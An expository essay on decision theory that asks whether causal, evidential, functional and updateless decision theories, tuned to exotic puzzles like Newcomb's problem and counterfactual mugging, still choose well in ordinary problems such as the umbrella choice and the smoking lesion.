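# Whether decision procedures built for exotic problems also behave well on ordinary ones

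## What counts as an ordinary problem, and what a guarantee would say

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will bring about. In most of everyday life, its advice is unsurprising and hardly anyone disputes it. The disputes come from invented problems, many of which involve a predictor who has studied the agent closely enough to forecast its choice and who sets the payoffs according to that forecast. Philosophers and computer scientists have designed several newer rules of choice largely to do well on such problems.

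Can anyone guarantee that a decision procedure built for exotic problems will also choose well in ordinary ones? Is there a general test that separates ordinary problems from those so contrived that success on them is no evidence that the procedure is good?

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, imagine a rule that always picks the option that comes first alphabetically. Agents who follow this rule do well if a reliable predictor rewards exactly them and punishes everyone else, but they do badly on almost every other problem. A high score on a strange problem is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a rule works on ordinary ones.

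### An umbrella and two boxes

A decision problem is a set of available acts and a rule that fixes the outcome of each act, given the state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella. Her two acts are taking it and leaving it, the two states are rain and no rain, and the three possible outcomes are that she ends up dry with her hands free, dry but carrying an umbrella, or wet.

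Suppose she values these outcomes at 10, 8 and 0, and puts the chance of rain at 30%. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 8, because it is worth 8 whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. She should therefore take it, and would do better to leave it only if the chance of rain were below 20%. The alphabetical chooser leaves it however likely rain is, because "leave" comes before "take".

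A decision procedure is a rule or algorithm that takes a description of a decision problem and returns an act. "Maximise expected utility" is a complete procedure for the umbrella problem, but Newcomb's problem exposed a gap in it. The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) introduced it to philosophers. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both.

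Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already set the contents of the boxes, so nothing the agent does now can change them. If p is the probability that the opaque box contains the million, that box alone is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more for any p, so the CDT agent takes both.

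Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it. If she takes one box, the million is 99% likely to be there, so that act is worth $990,000. If she takes both, the million is 1% likely to be there, so that act is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, and an EDT agent therefore takes one box. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reports more than fifty years of debate over who is right, with no consensus in sight.

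Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, first describes the same boxes and sums with no predictor and no other link between choice and contents. CDT and EDT agents then both take both boxes. With the payoffs unchanged, they disagree only when he adds the predictor, because her accuracy makes the choice evidence about a state that the choice cannot influence.

### Two senses of "ordinary"

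One could call a problem ordinary, in the wide sense, if no payoff in it depends on a model of the agent or on the agent's reasoning. This includes the umbrella problem but excludes Newcomb's problem. It also excludes a case that *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) mentions in passing, in which a machine may overheat if it computes for too long.

The narrow sense also requires the state to be statistically independent of the act, so that learning what the agent did would not change anyone's estimate of the state. A problem can meet this condition even when the act affects the outcome, as when a student decides whether to study for an exam. In the textbook's version, he is 90% likely to pass if he studies and 20% likely if he does not, and the utilities are 1 for passing after study, −8 for failing after study, 5 for passing after a good time and −2 for failing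 after a good time. "Pass" and "fail" are not independent of the act, but the states can be defined differently. Suppose there is a 20% chance that he would pass either way, a 70% chance that he would pass only if he studied, and a 10% chance that he would fail either way. If his choice neither affects nor reveals which of these holds, the problem is ordinary in the narrow sense. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, the same figures that the conditional probabilities give.

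But the freedom to redraw the states needs a limit, as Schmidtz and Wright's *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* shows. If we divide Newcomb's problem into "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", the states are statistically independent of the act, because in the paper's version she is right 90% of the time whichever act the agent takes. Yet the act helps determine whether the forecast she has already made turns out right. If we instead divide the problem into "million there" and "million not there", the act has no influence on the state but is strong evidence about it. The narrow sense requires a single division in which the states are both statistically independent of the act and unaffected by it, and neither of these divisions meets both conditions.

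Given such a division, the proof that CDT and EDT agree takes two lines. P(s) is the probability of state s, P(s|a) is its probability given act a, and U(a, s) is the utility of the outcome.

EDT maximises Σ P(s|a) × U(a, s), summed over the states.

CDT maximises Σ P(s) × U(a, s), summed over the same states.

If P(s|a) = P(s) for every state and every act, the two sums are identical, and so are the choices (leaving aside ties).

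### What the newer theories need

Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, needs its own condition. An FDT agent regards her choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would yield the best outcome. When she compares her options, she supposes that anything else that computes the function, or contains an accurate model of it, would change along with the output. In Newcomb's problem she takes one box, since she imagines the prediction changing with her decision.

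Statistical independence does not settle what an FDT agent will do. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if she forecasts that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the $1,000 behind. An agent who sees the million already knows the state, so her act is no further evidence about it, and P(s|a) = P(s) = 1. CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, for $1,001,000, if they ever see the large one full. The FDT agent leaves the $1,000, because she reasons that if her decision function returned "take both", the predictor would almost certainly have left the large box empty. She calculates an expected value of about $990,010 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

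So for FDT to agree with the others, the state must not depend on the output of the agent's decision function. Rain meets this condition because nothing in the clouds computes what the walker will decide. An exact copy of the agent deciding in another room would violate it, even though the copy is not modelling anybody. Yudkowsky and Soares give a more general result, that EDT, CDT and FDT return the same act whenever everything correlated with the act, except the decision function itself, is an effect of the act.

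Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, requires still more. A UDT agent chooses the policy, or map from observations to acts, that is best by her beliefs before she observes anything. Suppose the walker now sees a forecast. On 40% of mornings it is wet and the chance of rain is 60%; on the rest it is dry and the chance is 10%, so the overall chance of rain is still 30%. After a wet forecast, taking the umbrella is worth 8 and leaving it is worth 4. After a dry one, taking it is worth 8 and leaving it is worth 9. The policy "take it if wet, leave it if dry" is therefore worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 9 = 8.6, against 8 for always taking it and 7 for never taking it. An agent who looked at the forecast and then maximised expected utility would choose exactly the acts in this best policy.

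It does so because the sum splits into one term for each forecast, and each term contains only the act taken after that forecast. The split fails if the payoff after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after another. It also fails if the policy affects how likely each observation is, as it does with the transparent boxes. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, note that this issue can arise only where agents choose conditional policies, so it can't arise when the agent observes nothing before acting. They also attribute FDT's behaviour with the transparent boxes to its choosing policies in advance, and not to its unusual notion of dependence, since a version of CDT that chose policies in advance would leave the $1,000 too.

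No comparable result exists for ordinary problems in the wide sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* identifies the essential feature of Newcomb's problem as a correlation between an inferior act and a good state that the act does not promote. Such a correlation can arise without a predictor. For instance, if a voter believes that 1 or 2% of her candidate's supporters will decide as she does for the same reasons, EDT gives her a reason to vote that CDT does not. Defenders of EDT reply, at least for the medical examples, that the correlation disappears for an agent who knows her own desires. If they are wrong, EDT's good behavior on the narrow class of problems does not carry over to the wide one.

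### From formula to algorithm

All of this compares formulas. It assumes that the procedure can work out the quantities in them, and an actual algorithm may fail to.

Suppose an agent can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill, and no predictor is involved. EDT needs the probability of each outcome given each act, which is undefined when the act has probability zero. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, an agent who is certain she will take the $1 therefore cannot evaluate taking the $100. She takes the $1, which confirms her certainty. This is a real difficulty for a deterministic program that knows its own code well, and some agents that reason by proof can take $5 when they could have taken $10.

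CDT has a related problem. It needs a causal model in which the agent's act is a single element that one can set directly, and Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate description of a machine contains transistors but no such element. FDT's problem is worse, because its agent needs to know which parts of the world depend on her decision function, and MacDermott and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say how she could find this out, even in principle. An FDT agent who wrongly believed that the weather depended on her decisions might make absurd choices about carrying an umbrella and still follow the theory correctly.

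Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their equations would be intractable with a realistic model of the world. They expect limited approximations of the three theories to have similar relative strengths and weaknesses. They may be right, but they offer no theorem to support this.

### Four things a guarantee could mean

A guarantee that a decision procedure will choose well takes more than a record of good choices. Soares and Fallenstein describe an evolutionary algorithm that would have produced an oscillating circuit on a simulated board. On real hardware, it instead used the motherboard's tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. They conclude that we need a theoretical reason to expect good choices in situations nobody has tried. People who ask for such a reason can want different things.

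The weakest guarantee is that a theory agrees with expected utility in the narrow class. The algebra above shows that CDT and EDT do, and FDT and UDT do wherever their further conditions hold, but alphabetical choice does not. This guarantee covers only the theory's definition, so a programmer would still have to show that the code computes what the definition requires.

A more ambitious guarantee is that the agent gets the best achievable outcome on every problem in a stated class, meaning that it could not have done better by choosing differently. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which outcomes count as achievable. In Newcomb's problem, those who favour taking both boxes hold the contents fixed. On their view, the people who left with a million had been offered a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller sum, while those who left with $1,000 had been offered that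 or nothing. The textbook gives their comparison with air travel, where business-class passengers are richer than the rest, but flying business class would not make anyone rich. FDT's proponents let the prediction vary with the choice, so they count the million as achievable and think the two-boxer missed it. Each side can therefore claim this guarantee for Newcomb's problem by its own definition of "achievable".

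Requiring that an agent never be beaten by a rival is a different demand, because it compares her with other agents rather than with her own alternatives. No procedure can meet it unless the problems are restricted. The alphabet problem rewards only agents who choose by alphabetical order, and its mirror image rewards only those who choose by reverse alphabetical order. In such a problem, an agent can do as well as her options allow and still do worse than a rival. Causal decision theorists make a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem, which they think rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the reward there depends only on which act the predictor forecasts, not on how the agent reaches her decision, so anyone can get it by predictably taking one box. That seems to be a real difference between the two cases, though it does not by itself show that taking one box is rational.

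The last kind of guarantee limits total loss over repeated play. Suppose the walker doesn't know the local climate at first and faces the umbrella choice every morning without a forecast, when the true chance of rain is 30%. Each time she leaves the umbrella behind, she loses 1 unit of expected utility. If her procedure provably makes that mistake at most 30 times, her total loss never exceeds 30, which over ten thousand mornings averages at most 0.003 a day. Such a guarantee suits an agent who has to learn what its acts lead to, and it doesn't require correct beliefs at the start. It gives no protection on any particular morning, so it offers little to an agent who faces Newcomb's problem once.

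## Evidential decision theory and the smoking lesion

An EDT agent wins the million in Newcomb's problem because she treats her choice as evidence about what is in the box. Critics have long argued that the same reasoning would make her choose badly in medical decisions that involve no predictor, and their standard example is the smoking lesion.

The story supposes, contrary to fact, that smoking does not cause lung cancer. Smokers get cancer more often than other people only because a lesion (a gene, in many versions) causes both smoking and cancer, by separate routes. The agent believes all this. She slightly prefers to smoke, and she strongly prefers not to get cancer. *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), a dissertation on the foundations of CDT, calls the case Fisher's smoking gene problem, after the statistician Ronald Fisher. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on a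 book in defence of EDT, observes that almost everyone agrees that telling her to abstain is bad advice.

Suppose smoking is worth 10 units, cancer is worth −100, and people get cancer if and only if they have the lesion. The agent's probability of having the lesion is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she abstains. EDT scores smoking at 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −70 and abstaining at −0.2 × 100 = −20, so she abstains. But abstaining does not remove a lesion. If p is her probability of having it before she chooses, CDT scores smoking at 10 − 100p and abstaining at −100p. Smoking is better by 10 whatever p is, so the EDT agent gives up 10 units without preventing cancer.

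The smoking lesion is an ordinary problem in the wide sense but not in the narrow one, because the act is correlated with the state. A theory can recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem without recommending that people abstain from smoking here. FDT recommends taking one box, and *Smoking Lesion* notes that it also recommends smoking.

### The tickle defence

In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that EDT, properly applied, also recommends smoking. He thought the lesion could cause a rational person to smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking look like the best act. The agent in the story believes this, and she knows her own beliefs and desires. She can therefore estimate her chance of having the lesion from her craving before she acts. After that, neither smoking nor abstaining gives her any more evidence about the lesion.

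The "tickle" is whatever the agent notices in herself that carries the news. Huttegger illustrates it with a twinge in the little finger that occurs exactly when the predictor has filled the opaque box. Someone who feels the twinge knows that the million is there, whichever boxes she goes on to take. In the language of statistics, the tickle T screens off the lesion L from the act:

P(L | smoke, T) = P(L | abstain, T).

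Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has a "metatickle", a proposition that describes her own beliefs and desires, so his argument does not depend on a bodily sensation.

A population of 1,600 people shows how this can fit the original figures. Half crave cigarettes. Of those with the craving, 90% have the lesion, compared with 10% of those without it. Seven in eight people with the craving smoke, as does one in eight of those without it, and the lesion affects who smokes only through the craving.

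| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Craving | 700 people, 630 with the lesion | 100 people, 90 with the lesion |
| No craving | 100 people, 10 with the lesion | 700 people, 70 with the lesion |
| Everyone | 800 people, 640 with the lesion | 800 people, 160 with the lesion |

The bottom row gives the 80% and 20% that made the EDT agent abstain. In each of the other rows, smokers and abstainers have the lesion equally often. If the agent knows she has the craving, she scores smoking at 10 − 90 = −80 and abstaining at −90. If she knows she lacks it, and smoking is still worth 10 to her, she scores smoking at 0 and abstaining at −10. She smokes in both cases because smoking scores 10 higher, the same margin that CDT gives.

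### How well the agent must know herself

EDT can recommend smoking even if some correlation between smoking and the lesion remains. With these payoffs, it does so as long as the probability of the lesion given smoking exceeds its probability given abstaining by less than 0.1, because the value of smoking then outweighs the expected loss from the higher probability of the lesion.

That still requires very accurate introspection. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time about whether she has the craving, and her mistakes are independent of the lesion and of whether she smokes. Among people who judge that they have the craving, 88.75% of the smokers have the lesion and 55% of the abstainers do. EDT scores smoking at −78.75 and abstaining at −55, so she abstains. If she is right 99% of the time, the lesion rates are about 90% and 85%, and she smokes. She switches to smoking at about 98% accuracy,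 and a worse disease would raise that threshold.

David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, objected in 1981 that a decision theory should also guide partly rational agents correctly. He granted that a fully rational agent never faces a Newcomb problem, if rationality includes self-knowledge. But a partly rational agent might, because she cannot quite tell how strong her desires are or because something else influences her choice. Huttegger replies that CDT also makes demands that real people may fail to meet, such as weighing every relevant causal relationship, and that the fair comparison is between the best versions of the two theories. He adds, following Robert Stalnaker, that access to one's beliefs need not be conscious or articulate.

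This seems a reasonable way to compare theories as ideals, but it doesn't guarantee anything about everyday choices, which people make with imperfect self-knowledge. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* also points out that EDT itself doesn't require self-knowledge. An agent follows EDT if she chooses an act that maximises expected utility by her actual beliefs and desires, and she could do that reliably without knowing what they are.

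In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed suggests that an agent who is unaware of her desire to smoke would discover it while making up her mind. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* objects that this discovery comes too late. While she is undecided, smoking is still bad news. Once she is certain she will smoke, smoking is no longer news, but abstaining then has probability zero, so EDT can't evaluate it.

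Brian Skyrms found a different obstacle by modelling deliberation as a process in time. In his model, the agent grows more confident that she will choose whichever act currently scores higher, and the correlation between act and state fades as she approaches certainty about either act. In the smoking lesion, an undecided agent sees a gap of 0.6 between the two probabilities, so she leans towards abstaining. The gap narrows as she becomes surer that she will abstain, and when it reaches 0.1 the two acts tie. If she leaned any further, smoking would score higher and she would become less sure of abstaining. She therefore gets stuck, almost sure that she will abstain. Skyrms made the argument about Newcomb's problem, where the acts tie at a gap of 0.001 because $1,000 is a thousandth of $1,000,000.

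Huttegger answers that an agent in this position has no good reason to stop thinking, because some correlation remains and she can still learn about herself. If she keeps learning while the acts are tied, the correlation keeps shrinking and the acts are no longer tied. He shows that, for a broad class of models of this kind, EDT agents in Newcomb's problem end up taking both boxes. He assumes that the agent acts with what he calls integrity, meaning that her choice depends only on her beliefs, her utilities and a decision rule she endorses. He accepts that an agent can doubt that she meets this condition without being obviously irrational.

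### When the act is itself the symptom

Eells assumed that the lesion works through desire. Bas van Fraassen suggested a version in which it also affects whether people act on their intention to smoke or abstain. Suppose half of all people have the lesion, the agent is equally likely to resolve to smoke or to abstain, and her resolution is independent of the lesion. People without the lesion always do what they resolve to do. People with it always smoke if they resolve to, but half of those who resolve to abstain smoke anyway. Smoking is then evidence of the lesion even for an agent who knows her own desires. The probability of the lesion is 0.6 given smoking and one third given abstaining, so EDT scores smoking at −50 and abstaining at about −33, and recommends abstaining.

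Ahmed replies that the agent's options are wrongly described, and *Realistic Newcomb Problems* accepts this. She can choose only whether to try to smoke, and trying is no evidence of the lesion. Resolving to smoke then scores 10 − 50 = −40. Resolving to abstain scores −47.5, because she will still end up smoking a quarter of the time. The reply works here, but it leaves EDT dependent on someone listing the options at the right point between the intention and the act.

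Eells and Elliott Sober instead required slips to be random with respect to the outcome. They argued that an agent who thinks something will make her act fit the correlation, whatever she decides, should not regard her situation as one for rational decision. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, answers that slips can be non-random without making the act inevitable. In the example above, a person with the lesion who resolves to abstain succeeds half the time, so she has good reason to deliberate, and EDT applied to the acts still gives her the wrong advice.

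A lesion might also affect the reasoning that produces the choice. *The Smoking Lesion Doesn't Really Distinguish EDT from CDT* warns that the question may then be ill defined, since the agent may be unable to carry out some of the strategies being compared. Troll Bridge, a problem for agents that reason by proof, has a similar structure. Ahmed offers an argument that would rule out many such cases. Suppose the agent knows that smoking is worse news than abstaining, and knows that if she abstains it will be for that reason. Then abstaining shows only that she responds to bad news, which is no evidence about whether she has the lesion. So smoking is not worse news than abstaining, which contradicts the supposition.

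*Realistic Newcomb Problems* constructs a case to escape this argument. The gene now causes a desire so strong that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. The agent lacks the gene but doesn't know it, and she cannot tell by introspection how much she wants to smoke. Suppose she gives the gene a probability of 0.2 and thinks that everyone with it smokes, along with half of everyone else. The probability of the gene is then one third if she smokes and zero if she abstains. By her actual utilities, smoking scores about −23 and abstaining scores 0, so EDT recommends abstaining. She cannot work this out, because she doesn't know her own utilities. Ahmed's argument therefore doesn't apply, since it requires her to know that smoking is bad news. The commentary expresses some doubt that the case is coherent, but if it is, EDT needs a defence other than Eells's.

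### What happens to the million

If the tickle defence works in general, it also works in Newcomb's problem. The predictor presumably relies on the same beliefs and desires that lead to the choice, so an agent who already knows them learns nothing about the opaque box from choosing. EDT then recommends taking both boxes for the extra $1,000. A reliable predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. Eells accepted this result because he wanted to show that EDT gives the same recommendations as CDT without a notion of causation.

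The tickle defence is less welcome to anyone who prefers EDT because EDT wins the million. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, list Ahmed among the defenders of taking one box. He also endorses the tickle defence in the medical cases. Holding both positions requires a difference between the predictor and the lesion, and there may be one. A predictor who has simulated the agent's whole deliberation could know things about her choice that she can't find by introspection, whereas she can detect a lesion that works through a craving. But this difference lies in the details of the two cases, and EDT's formula doesn't refer to predictors or lesions. If the lesion worked through a channel that introspection couldn't reach, EDT would abstain from smoking for the same reason it takes one box.

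Some evidentialists prefer not to rely on the defence. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* argues that the defence does not apply to the standard medical version of Solomon's Problem, a relative of the smoking lesion, and that evidential reasoning seems to win there anyway. This keeps EDT consistent but requires accepting the advice that almost everyone else rejects.

### Popcorn and red lights

In the smoking lesion, smoking is the better act whether or not the agent has the lesion, so EDT recommends the right act once the correlation is removed. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, describes a case where the better act depends on the circumstances. A cinemagoer wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She believes that the cinema flashes "popcorn" on the screen, too briefly to notice consciously, if and only if there is some to buy. She also believes that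 she is very suggestible and will almost certainly go to the lobby only if the signal moves her. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn.

Suppose she thinks the chance of popcorn is 5%, but 90% given that she goes. A successful trip is worth 10 and a wasted one −10, while staying is worth −2 if there is popcorn and 0 if there is none. Under CDT, going scores −9 and staying −0.1. Under EDT, going scores 8 and staying about 0. If she follows EDT, she becomes convinced as she deliberates that she will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. Sobel grants Eells that the correlation may then disappear, leaving her equally sure of the popcorn whether she goes or stays. She still goes, because her reasoning has already led her to believe, falsely, that there is popcorn in the lobby. An evidentialist might reply that a trip prompted by reasoning is not evidence of a signal.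 But the agent can use that reply only if she knows that the signal did not influence her, and she has no way to notice the signal.

Sobel tests a related proposal by Richard Jeffrey on the same case. Jeffrey suggested choosing an act that would still score at least as well as any other if one had finally decided on it. Staying fails this test, because if she had decided to stay and then found herself going, that would be excellent evidence that the signal was at work. Going passes, so Jeffrey's proposal also implies that she should go to the lobby.

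Isaacs and Levinstein give a version of the charge that they think the tickle defense can't answer. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with probability 90% after tails and 10% after heads, and green otherwise. Whenever it is red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red too. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red. He now sees red. If he is someone who doesn't pay, the chance of torture is 90%. If he is someone who pays, he may have rigged this light himself, in which case its color is no evidence about the coin. The chance of torture is then lower, about 87% in the version where they calculate it exactly.

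EDT recommends that John pay, although people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't. Knowing his desires doesn't change the recommendation, because the news comes from what he actually does in the other round. The case involves no exotic predictor, and Isaacs and Levinstein note that a twin who chooses alike could replace the memory loss, but it is still far from everyday life. They compare it with a company that warns customers of coming migraines and, for a fee, adds false alarms. An agent following EDT would not buy the false alarms, but would count it as good news to learn that they had already bought them. EDT makes the mistake only when a present choice is evidence of the agent's own choice at another time, or of a twin's choice.

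### Which correlations matter

A correlation in a medical study does not by itself take a problem out of the ordinary class. The 80% and 20% in the lesion story describe a population in which most people followed their cravings, but EDT uses the agent's own probability given everything she knows. If she can read her cravings accurately, the study's correlation between lesion and act does not bear on her decision. Any correlation that remains puts the problem outside the narrow class, whether it comes from a lesion, a subliminal signal or a predictor.

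Whether a problem is ordinary in the narrow sense therefore depends on what the agent knows about herself as well as on the payoffs and the causal story, and two people with the same statistics and tastes can differ in that knowledge. EDT can also choose well in the lesion case without strict independence. The agent who judges her cravings correctly 99% of the time still faces a small correlation, but it is too weak to outweigh the value of a cigarette, so she smokes. Her neighbour, who judges hers correctly 90% of the time, abstains, though this does nothing to lower her risk of cancer.

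## Counterfactual mugging and the Pathological Decision Challenge

CDT and EDT disagree about the smoking lesion unless the agent knows herself well, but they agree about a later puzzle in which she learns how a coin landed before she chooses. Vladimir Nesov posted it on the forum LessWrong in March 2009 as *Counterfactual Mugging*. A predictor called Omega, which the agent knows to be honest, tells her that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would hand over the $100 after tails. She had not heard of the game before the toss, and she will never meet Omega again.

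Under both CDT and EDT, she keeps her money, because she knows that the coin landed tails and that paying would neither cause a gain nor be evidence of one. UDT compares policies using the beliefs she had before the toss. "Pay if asked" is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and "refuse if asked" is worth $0, so a UDT agent pays.

Choosing a policy in advance matters here, unlike in the case of the walker with a forecast, because the payoff after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails. Paying is also harder to accept than taking one box in Newcomb's problem, where the agent who does so usually leaves with a million dollars. An agent who pays Omega knows beforehand that she will leave $100 poorer.

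### Whether to pay

Hardly anyone denies that the agent should commit to paying if she can do so before the toss. Nesov imagines a contract under which she would lose $1,000 if she refused Omega. Once she has signed it, refusing costs more than paying, so a CDT agent pays too. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry, *Counterfactual Mugging*, the dispute is about what an agent should do if she made no such commitment.

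One commenter under Nesov's post, who worked on decision systems for AI, argued that any agent who refuses to pay in such cases would, given the chance, modify herself into one who pays. He saw little point in studying theories that are unstable in this way. Another commenter answered that the value of a commitment depends on what the agent knows when she evaluates it. Before the toss, she would like to be committed to paying, but once she knows the coin landed tails, she would rather have been committed to refusing. Someone who thinks that new information should govern a choice can accept the self-modification argument, which concerns what she would have wanted earlier, and still keep the $100.

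Other arguments for paying appeal to a real gain. If Omega makes its prediction by running a perfect simulation of the agent, she can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she is, paying earns the real agent $10,000. That gives even a CDT agent a reason to pay, provided she cares what the real agent receives. But this changes the puzzle, since Nesov stipulates that her decision will change nothing else in reality.

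The wiki entry describes a symmetric version, which Chris Leong and another LessWrong user proposed independently. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after the opposite result. A UDT agent ends up with $9,900 whether the coin lands heads or tails, while an agent who disregards the result that did not occur ends up with nothing. This is a stronger case for choosing by policy than the original problem, because the agent who pays is better off after either result. It does not settle the original problem, where the agent who pays is worse off after tails.

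*Embedded Agency* (2019) replaces the generous stranger with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. He can't see her face, but he is very good at working out how she reasons. If she draws a low card, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer that any hidden card is high, so she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time.

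When Alice hides a low card, she is doing what the UDT agent does when it pays Omega. She gives up 25 cents when she draws the low card because the same policy saves her 75 cents when she draws the high one. Keeping a secret is ordinary, but the game fails even the wide definition of an ordinary problem because Alice's loss depends on Bob's model of her. People guess at one another's reasoning all the time, so that definition excludes much of everyday life.

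### What paying costs elsewhere

Being willing to pay Omega need not make an agent worse at ordinary decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent who selects policies can always select the one that responds to each observation as an updating agent would. She departs from that policy only when another is better. A single policy can include both "pay Omega" and "take the umbrella if rain is forecast".

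"Better" here means better on average, by the beliefs she started with. As *Embedded Agency* notes, UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, which no real agent can do. It is also unclear how much the earlier self should already know. In another variant from the wiki entry, Omega uses the 10,000th digit of pi in place of a coin, with an even digit counting as tails. If the digit is even, a UDT agent that starts out uncertain of the digit will pay, but a UDT agent that starts out knowing it will refuse, because by its starting beliefs paying only loses money.

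### The Pathological Decision Challenge

In August 2009 a LessWrong contributor asked whether work on strange problems might produce decision procedures that do worse on normal ones, and illustrated the worry with an invented game called the Pathological Decision Challenge.

Omega gives the agent a set of well-known puzzles, including Newcomb's problem, without telling her that there is a further test. If her answer to every puzzle differs from the normal rational one, she receives a bonus that far outweighs her losses on the puzzles. However, Omega also models her, and it withholds the bonus if she would have deliberately failed the puzzles had she known about the bonus but not about this last condition.

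A sensible agent meets neither condition for the bonus, because she answers the puzzles well and would have failed them on purpose if she had known of it. An incompetent agent who wanted the bonus would also miss out, since she too would fail on purpose if she knew of it. One kind of agent who does collect always picks the act she expects to be worst. She fails every puzzle, and if she knew of the bonus she would regard failing as the best option and avoid it. She also leaves her umbrella at home whenever she would do better to take it.

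The contributor worried that if people keep adjusting a decision procedure until it wins the latest extreme case, they may damage its performance in everyday ones. Another worry was that nobody had a precise way to tell a pathological problem from one that is merely weird. This challenge is easy to recognise as pathological because its last condition inverts the agent's judgement, but some future elaboration of counterfactual mugging might hide the same defect. The contributor doubted that anyone could prove that problems without an explicit inverter are safe. The contributor did not object to paying Omega, and accepted that paying might follow from a simple rule that also gives the right answers in more reasonable cases.

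### Honest predictors and rare ones

Several replies tried to dismiss the challenge as a bad puzzle. One commenter argued that a being that conceals a whole category of payoffs is not Omega, because Omega is defined as honest. The commenter also said that the standard puzzles never reward irrationality, and that an algorithm that wins in them also wins in the ordinary situations they caricature.

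That separates the challenge from Nesov's problem, in which the agent hears all the terms before she decides, but it doesn't give a general way to tell pathological problems from normal ones, since the predictor who rewards only alphabetical choosers could announce her terms openly and her game would be just as contrived.

A real agent also has to judge whether Omega is honest, which a puzzle's author can simply stipulate. Another commenter argued that anyone who meets a supposed Omega should at first assume it is a human trying to fool them, and refuse to pay until they have extraordinary evidence. Suppose a fraction r of the beings who offer this game are genuine, and the rest are swindlers who always claim that the coin landed tails. Paying everyone who asks is then worth r × $4,950 − (1 − r) × $100 per encounter, which is positive when r is above about 2%. But an agent known to pay would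 attract swindlers, and r would fall.

Another reply was that pathological cases are unlikely, and that if they became common, people would adapt and the problem would become a more normal one. But even an unlikely case can affect the decision when the bonus can be any size. Suppose the puzzles are worth 1 unit in total and the bonus is worth a million. If the agent gives the challenge a probability of more than one in a million, and considers no other strange games, then under UDT she should fail the puzzles. Her policy must also be to answer them properly if she hears of the bonus alone. Adaptation would require people to find out what earned the bonus, which is kept secret in the challenge. Later proposals build on the first half of this reply by weighting problems by how likely they are.

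Someone else invoked the "no free lunch" principle, that for every algorithm one can construct a problem on which it does badly. This is true, but it supports the contributor's worry more than it answers it. If every procedure fails somewhere, its designer has to decide which failures matter, and the principle doesn't help with that decision.

### The insurance analogy

In the most interesting reply, a commenter claimed that people face counterfactual muggings all the time in the form of insurance. He or she imagined an insurer asking a homeowner for $1,000 in a year when her house is not going to burn down. If the house had been going to burn down, the insurer would have given her $300,000, but only if she was the sort of person who pays $1,000 in every safe year.

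Critics first objected that insurers don't simulate their customers but charge everyone every year, before anyone knows whose house will burn. The commenter answered that the parallel doesn't need a simulation. A homeowner can't buy insurance only for the year of the fire, just as someone facing Omega can't refuse to pay after tails and still collect after heads.

The second objection was that a customer buys insurance because she thinks her house might burn down, whereas in the mugging she is supposed to pay even though she knows that the event she would have been paid for did not happen. The commenter replied that people don't regret their insurance after a year without a fire, so the purchase should not be judged by what they know at the end of the year. A critic pointed out that he would not regret buying a policy that was the best choice given what he knew, but he would not have bought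 it if he had known then that he would never claim.

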